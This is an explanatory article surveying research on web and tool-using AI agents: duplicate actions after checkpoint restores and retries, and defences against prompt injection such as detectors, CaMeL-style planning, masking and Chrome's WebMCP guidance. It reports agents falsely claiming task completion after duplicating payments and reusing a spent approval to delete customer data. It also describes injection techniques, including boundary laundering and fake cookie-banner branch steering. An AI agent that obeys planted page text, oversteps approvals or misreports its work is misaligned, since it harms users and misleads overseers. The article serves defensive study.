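Many agent frameworks can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's state, and return to it after a failure. Returning to the checkpoint removes an error from the agent's context, but it doesn't undo what the agent did to outside systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then crashes while confirming the receipt, and the framework returns it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now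 has no record of the payment, so it pays again.

The bank would ignore a repeated request with the same reference number, often called an idempotency key. But the restored agent generates a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier state could make it repeat a payment. They used the Claude Code harness, a small open model (Qwen3-32B) and a simulated bank. All ten restored runs paid twice, while none of ten runs without a restore did. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once. A payee could also exploit this by running the receipt service and crashing the agent on purpose. A restored agent may also regain a single-use approval that it has already used. In two trials, the agent reused a manager's approval to delete a second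 customer's data, and only a server that kept its own list of used approvals stopped it.

An agent can repeat an action without any checkpoint. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps, mostly a shop. They looked at cases where a program made one or two changes and then failed, and the agent rewrote it and tried again. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's later actions did harm that remained at the end of the run. Trofimov and Novikov estimate the rate at about 25% after adjusting for how they chose the cases. The agent repeated an earlier change in 20 of the 30 cases. In four cases it destroyed something, for example by emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the models tested were old or small.

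Newer models often check before they retry, but this fails if the first request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services, such as billing and email, that they reached through software tools. When a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent another, which led to duplicates in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

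### Keys, logs and compensating actions

Waiting before checking helps if the delay is short and predictable. In one condition of Li's tests, every request arrived 90 seconds late, and agents that waited two minutes before checking got the task exactly right 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour succeeded only 84% of the time, and the average run took 50 minutes.

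Idempotency keys add no delay, and agents used them in 98% of runs when every service accepted them. With the widely varying delays, agents then got the task exactly right 92% of the time, more often than by waiting up to an hour. With the fixed delay, they did so 91% of the time, less often than agents that waited two minutes, although duplicates still fell from 61% to 9%. In a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, keys made no measurable difference because gpt-oss-20b kept generating new ones when it rewrote its programs. The two results are compatible because a key prevents duplicates only if the retry reuses it, which is easier for a strong model repeating a single request than for a small model rewriting a whole program. Even a strong model may no longer have the key after a restore, so the harness should store it. An agent that clicks "Pay" on a web page usually can't attach a key and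 depends on the site to catch repeats.

Another remedy is a log of completed actions that the restore doesn't erase. Zheng and colleagues propose one in which a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, the harness returns the earlier result without sending the new request. If the recipient or amount has changed, the harness blocks the request until someone explicitly approves a new course. They hadn't built this system when they published the proposal, and the language model could make mistakes or be fooled.

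Trofimov and Novikov estimated how well a simpler log would have worked by checking which harmful requests matched an earlier one. Depending on how strictly it compared requests, the log would have caught all the harm in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. It would not have caught all the harm in any of the six cases with a new mistake, because a first wrong order doesn't repeat anything. It would also have matched necessary requests in 30 runs, 23 of which had no harm. For example, an agent may have to put a product back in the cart after emptying it.

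After an error, the agent can take a compensating action, such as cancelling an extra booking or requesting a refund. It has to know exactly which actions went through, because if it guesses, it may delete something the user wanted to keep. The remedy may also be incomplete, since a refund can leave a fee and nobody can unsend an email. A harness can avoid some of these problems by holding back changes until they are all ready, but most websites offer no way to do this.

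### What the methods cost

| Method | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation and reminders | Simulated customer service; coding for reminders only | A second model's check of every action, and a question to the user at about one step in six |
| Reading the page on signals | Nothing yet | An extra model call at each signal |
| Choosing among finished runs | Coding, command-line work, science, web research | Several complete runs for each task |
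| Redoing steps after the first contradiction | Planning and research questions | Extra text for the model to process, though 3 to 5 times less than rival methods |
| Training on recovery | Desktop applications | More than a million practice runs before the agent is used |
| Waiting before a retry | Simulated services | Minutes to an hour of delay |
| Idempotency keys | Simulated services | Support from every service |

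False alarms are another problem. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will interrupt 64% of error-free 50-step runs. Correct alarms can also be unnecessary, because agents repair many errors themselves, as Duan and colleagues found. An interruption could disturb a recovery already under way, but these trials don't measure how often that happens.

Whether an alarm is worth raising depends on the action. Suppose answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and buying the wrong ticket costs $200. If the user always spots the mistake when asked, asking before the purchase is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%. If the user spots only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 0.5%. Asking before a search that the agent can repeat in seconds would almost never be worthwhile.

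## Trials of defences against hostile web content

Asking the user before each purchase can stop an accidental one, but a hostile page can make the wrong purchase look right. Some defences against such pages train the model to resist hostile text. Others block the text, make the agent plan before it reads the page, or restrict what the agent can do.

### Training the model and marking the text

Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text from a page. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore instructions in web pages and tool results, and that Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. StruQ, a research method, also gives the model instructions and data through separate channels.

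Marking changes the text a model reads without changing the model. In "spotlighting", the harness marks or encodes untrusted text so that its origin stands out. In "sandwich prompting", it repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that such methods generally rely on learned behaviour and so give no firm guarantee. The tool agent-browser, which lets agents operate a browser, encloses page text between markers containing a one-time code that a page can't easily forge, but its documentation calls the markers "provenance cues, not a prompt-injection security boundary".

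Training and marking can be used on any website and let the agent read the whole page, but resistance varies greatly between models. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary browser agents with planted texts from WASP in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. The texts diverted Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0% of cases on a replica of GitLab and 25% on a replica forum, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 46% and 50%. The attacks reached their goal in at most 5.6% of cases for any combination of model, site and agent. The models differ in many ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

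*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that training models to ignore page content suits web agents poorly, because what an agent reads in one step has to influence the next.

### BrowseSafe: detecting hostile text

Perplexity has released BrowseSafe, a detector meant to keep hostile text away from the agent, which was trained on much messier pages than those in earlier datasets. Zhang and colleagues took anonymized text from real websites and wrapped it in realistic page code. They added harmless "distractors", such as hidden form fields and code comments, which look like places where an attacker might hide something. In the hostile samples they also planted an attack, either in hidden code or in a rewritten part of the visible text. This gave 14,719 samples, 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing.

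Detectors trained without the distractors just memorized the vocabulary of attacks. Across more than 20 detection models, average accuracy fell from 90% on pages with no distractors to 81% on pages with three.

In the proposed system, detection begins whenever a tool returns content from outside:

1. The harness takes the raw content and discards any summary a model has written, since the attack may already have influenced it.
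2. It splits long pages into chunks, and a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3-30B classifies the chunks in parallel.
3. If any chunk looks hostile, the harness blocks the whole page. Borderline cases can go to a slower reasoning model.
4. The agent receives a placeholder that explains the block without repeating the hostile text. Without an explanation, the agent might assume a technical fault and try again.

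The BrowseSafe detector caught 84.1% of the hostile samples when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.904. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1 score among the general-purpose models, 0.863, but it took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one second. Sonnet also refused to classify between 419 and 669 of the test samples, depending on its settings.

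About 98% of BrowseSafe's alarms were correct, but judging by its scores, roughly half the test samples were hostile. If only one page in a thousand were hostile, a 1% false-alarm rate would make about 12 of every 13 alarms false. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one of them to a false alarm.

The detector also did worse on unfamiliar attacks. Its F1 score was 0.863 when Zhang and colleagues tested it on types of attack they had kept out of the training data, and 0.788 when they tested it on attacks in parts of the page they had kept out. New websites caused no such drop. An attacker can put an attack in a new part of the page, and BrowseSafe doesn't examine images.

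These tests measured how well pages were classified, so they do not show how often attacks would succeed against an agent or how many fewer tasks it would complete. An agent might ignore some of the 16% of attacks that go undetected, or fail a task because of a false alarm.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to work without having to recognize attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it as dividing the work between a planning model, a reading model and an interpreter. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program before any outside text arrives. The reading model processes outside text but has no tools, so a planted instruction can change only the answer it returns. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks the source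 of each value and checks every tool call against security rules, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone not authorized to read it.

Piet and colleagues use the example of a user who wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. Suppose the user wants the agent to order them too, and a review of a $2,000 pair tells agents to ignore the budget and ship to a different address. A purchase could then go as follows:

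1. The planning model writes a program that searches the shop, removes products costing $200 or more, checks that each remaining description mentions noise cancelling, picks the highest-rated product and orders it to the user's saved address.
2. The interpreter runs the search and labels the results as coming from the shop. The planning model never sees them.
3. The reading model gets one description at a time and answers yes or no.
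4. Ordinary code compares prices and ratings. The $2,000 pair drops out because of its price, whatever its reviews say.
5. Before placing the order, the interpreter checks where each value came from. Its rules let the product number come from the shop, but the address only from the user's account. It would therefore reject an address from a review.

An ordinary agent might read the review immediately before choosing its next click.

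*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tools such as email and banking, with comparable task performance. CaMeL labels data by its source, which blocks attacks that alter a recipient's address or a file name.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a lead agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address as well. The lead agent pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. That agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added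 the extra email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeps the source labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and never with the remedy. The agents completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

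### Applying the separation to websites

CaMeL's original tools, such as "send email", have fixed meanings, but a click at the same position on the screen might open a product on one page and buy it on another. Researchers have dealt with this problem in several ways.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A planning model writes the whole plan as a program without seeing the screen, and a separate vision model finds buttons when the program runs. The plan therefore has to anticipate cookie banners, failed clicks and different starting pages. Plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

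In the headline result, the system retains up to 57% of the performance of a strong unprotected model. This figure comes from 109 desktop tasks, evidently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate matters more for tasks that involve a user's real bank account, because those need to work the first time.

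Chow and colleagues replaced clicks with named functions, such as "search products", on four replica websites from the WebArena benchmark. They built the functions by hand, using the sites' own programming interfaces where possible and scripted browser actions elsewhere. Their agent, Baya, writes and tests a program before it visits the site. An ordinary step-by-step agent with access to the same interfaces completed fewer tasks than Baya, so the interfaces alone don't explain Baya's advantage.

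Most tasks seem to suit this approach. Piet and colleagues classified 860 WebArena tasks by hand and judged that a fixed program could handle 81% without any model reading the page. The other 19% needed a model to read the page, for example to judge whether a review was negative, but none needed a new plan during the task. This assumes that every site offers a complete set of functions, whereas the replica forum's own interface supports only 33% of its tasks.

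*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which hides the untrusted parts of a page from the agent. The agent sees a label such as "user comment" in place of the comment. It can query a reading model about the hidden text, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. An instruction to visit a hostile site doesn't fit any of these forms. If the agent needs free text, the user has to approve it first.

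In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) combined masking with planning. At each step, the agent looks at the masked page and writes a short program for its next action, including any questions about the hidden text and how it may use the answers. The agent can type free text from the page into a field or include it in the final answer, but the planning model never reads that text.

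| Design | When it plans | Tasks completed, without and with protection | Attacks that diverted the agent, without and with protection | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for screens | Once, before seeing the screen | Kept 28% of completed tasks in one attempt, 57% in five | Blocked by design, no rate given | 1.9 times the tokens |
| Baya | Before visiting the site, with repairs after errors | 66.7% and 77.8% | 16.2% and 0% | 2 times the price, 3.8 times the time |
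| Untrusted Content Masking | At each step | Little change | 0% with protection | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price |
| Secure-CUA | At each step | 55.1% and 53.6% | Not tested under attack | About 3 times the time |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. Baya's baseline here is the agent with the same interfaces. An agent that used only the browser completed 55.1% of tasks, and attacks diverted it 25.5% of the time. Chow and colleagues also ran the masking system on 154 GitLab tasks. It completed 75.3% of them, compared with 92.9% for Baya. The masking system cost about $4 per task there, compared with an average of 70 cents for Baya across all four sites.

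### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some safeguards try to contain the damage if an attack succeeds. One limits the agent to the sites its task requires. Nikolić and colleagues describe a design for Chrome in which the browser doesn't show the model frames from unrelated sites, and a second model, which never reads web content, vets each action. This would protect a user whose webmail page carries a hostile advert. Google published the design in December 2025, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found soon afterwards that Gemini in Chrome could still read a frame from another site, so the protection may have been incomplete then.

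Site permissions can't show why an agent chose an action. Choudhary and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The agent also has permission to edit the product's title, so if the review contains an instruction to paste the text there, the agent can follow it without violating any permission. An agent could also leak private data on a permitted site by posting it in a public comment.

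The tests of OpenAI's Operator showed that asking users to confirm state-changing actions helps only if they read the question. Piet and colleagues warn that people get used to approving requests. Wu and colleagues recommend action checks only as a fallback, because many harmful steps look like ordinary clicks or form entries when the agent takes them.

Source labels can limit what an agent does with its notes. If the note "the airline's site adds a fee" is labelled "from a reseller's page", the harness can block the agent from using it as a reason to pay the reseller. Secure-CUA applies a strict version of this idea within a task by keeping untrusted text out of the history that the planning model reads, even after the agent has typed that text into a form. To protect persistent memory, the label would also have to stay attached through summaries, merged entries and messages to other agents.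 Memory poisoning shows what can happen without a label, and boundary laundering shows that losing the label once can be enough for an attack to work.

Chrome has also published guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer their functions to agents as tools. Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, summarizes the advice to people who build agents:

- Treat every tool as able to change something unless it is explicitly marked as read-only.
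- Limit the sites the agent can interact with, especially when the user is logged in.
- Keep a person involved.
- Mark untrusted content, scan tool descriptions and outputs for injections, and have a second model review planned tool calls.

In guidance updated in September, Chrome (2026) also asks websites to add an "untrustedContentHint" to tools where appropriate, for example if a tool returns customer reviews. Search Engine Journal quotes another of Chrome's rules, "Only expose your tools to origins that you trust."

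These hints help honest websites cooperate with agents, but a hostile site could leave out the hint or mark a payment tool as read-only. Agent-browser therefore treats tool names, descriptions and hints from a page as untrusted. The rules may also change, since in October Chrome (2026) still described WebMCP as an origin trial, a limited public test.

### Are layered safeguards enough?

Some researchers and vendors think that trained models and several layers of safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because an attack has to get past the model's training, the detector and the check on actions. If training stops 90% of attacks and a detector catches 84%, 1.6% get through both, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because a subtle text that fools one model may fool another.

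The best evidence for this view comes from the makers' own results. In one, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards on. Tests by Chow and colleagues also provide some support. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to the sites' interfaces, none of the 84 planted texts diverted it, even without a separate plan. In the forum cases it completed 92% of the users' tasks, while Baya completed 61% with the same model. Layered safeguards also work on unprepared sites and on tasks that cannot be planned in advance.

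Others, including Piet and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues, argue that only limits enforced outside the model provide a guarantee. A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested, and defences tested only against fixed attacks have often done worse against attacks adapted to them. Enforced limits don't depend on how the attacker words the text. The best evidence for this view comes from Baya, which no attack diverted with any of three models. In an ordinary browser agent, planted texts diverted one of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about half the time.

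Both sides accept that training alone can't guarantee safety, but they disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Chrome's guidance (2026) states that because language models are probabilistic, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", and recommends several layers of defence.

The guarantees assume that the site's owner is honest and that someone has correctly separated trusted from untrusted content, since a single missed comment box could let an attack through. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to separate the content by hand. When a language model wrote the rules, it missed 5.8% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab, but none on Reddit.

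Enforced separation therefore suits familiar sites where an agent can spend money or change an account. Half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, according to a figure Nikolić and colleagues cite, so preparing the most popular sites could cover much of what people do online. Enforced separation offers little protection on a page the attacker fully controls, like the fake software manual that asked agents for $3. On unfamiliar sites, users have to rely on layered safeguards and can limit any damage by giving the agent no access to money or private accounts.

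### The conflict between isolation and recovery

Agents recover from errors by looking at the page again and changing their plan, but each new look is another chance for hostile text to influence them. An agent that follows a plan fixed in advance avoids this risk but can't respond to anything the plan's author didn't expect.

Even a spelling mistake can make a fixed plan fail. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture". An ordinary agent would correct the spelling after the search returned nothing, but a fixed program might search for the misspelled word and stop.

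Choudhary and colleagues measured how much this rigidity reduces success on 400 WebArena tasks, with three models and five runs of each task. The unprotected agent succeeded in 55.12% of runs. Secure-CUA, which makes a new plan at each step from the masked page, succeeded in 53.55%. CaMeL for screens, which follows one fixed plan, succeeded in 13.17%. Isolation therefore reduced success only slightly when the agent could still see the trusted parts of the page and replan.

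The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by a fixed plan, because GPT-5 wrote all the fixed plans, while Secure-CUA planned with the newer Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Secure-CUA's average loss was small, but its results varied widely by model. With Gemini it did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, by as much as 20.4 percentage points, while with Opus 5 it did up to 13.4 points worse. None of these runs included an attack, so they measure how protection affects the agent's performance, not how well it stops attacks.

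Adding alternatives to a fixed plan can recover some of the lost ability. Foerster and colleagues compared simple plans with plans that check the screen before each action and include fallback branches. On 60 desktop tasks, with three attempts at each, the simple plans succeeded 18.3% of the time and the fuller ones 58.3%. The researchers also tested a version that called the planner again at every step without giving it the results of earlier actions. This version succeeded on 33.3% of first attempts, compared with 41.7% for the single plan, and used nearly 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Replanning seems to help mainly when the planner receives new information.

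If Baya's program fails, the planning model receives an error message and can repair the program up to three times. In one example, a shop's documentation lists the quantity as optional, but the shop returns an error without it. The message identifies the missing field, and the planning model adds it. Error messages must not contain text from the site's users, because an attacker could use it to address the planning model directly. This could happen if a function reported "no product called…" and copied a name the attacker had written.

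This channel handles errors the software can recognize, but an empty search result doesn't count as one, so the "furnture" problem could remain. A repair can also be risky after a state-changing action because the new program could repeat an order, just as an agent restored from a checkpoint can pay twice.

When a program can't continue, Piet and colleagues suggest that the agent stop and tell the user, or write a new program using only the error code and the user's clarification. If the user agrees, the agent can also switch to ordinary step-by-step browsing that is either read-only or requires confirmation for each change. These options let the agent recover in some cases without giving a hostile page the agent's full powers.

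### False data within an approved plan

Separation stops a page from adding actions to the plan, but the page still supplies data that the plan uses. Foerster and colleagues call one way of exploiting this "branch steering". Their agent's plans often begin by closing cookie banners, so they built an advert that looked like one. The vision model found the fake banner, and the agent followed its original plan and clicked it, which led to the attacker's site.

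In trials, comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught some fake banners but missed adverts whose code the attacker controlled. Having a second model check also failed to stop an attack that subtly changed an advert's pixels, even with settings that produced many false alarms.

Choudhary and colleagues attacked the same system differently. The plan was to upvote a particular forum post, but hostile content misled the vision model about where the button was. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted another post instead. Secure-CUA is designed to prevent this by locating buttons on the masked page, where the hostile content isn't visible.

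A reading model can still give a false answer even when the agent clicks the right button. Nikolić and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the model answer "yes" when asked whether an issue is critical, which would lead the agent to choose the wrong issue. Reading each review separately stops one hostile review from changing how the model judges the others. If the agent expects only one match, it could also check all the candidates and treat several matches as a warning sign.

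Only 11 of Baya's 627 programs (1.8%) called a language model while running, so page text rarely reached a model. But ordinary code also accepts a false price or an inflated rating. In the headphone example, a seller could win the order by falsely claiming that a cheap pair has noise cancelling, because the plan checks this against the seller's own description.
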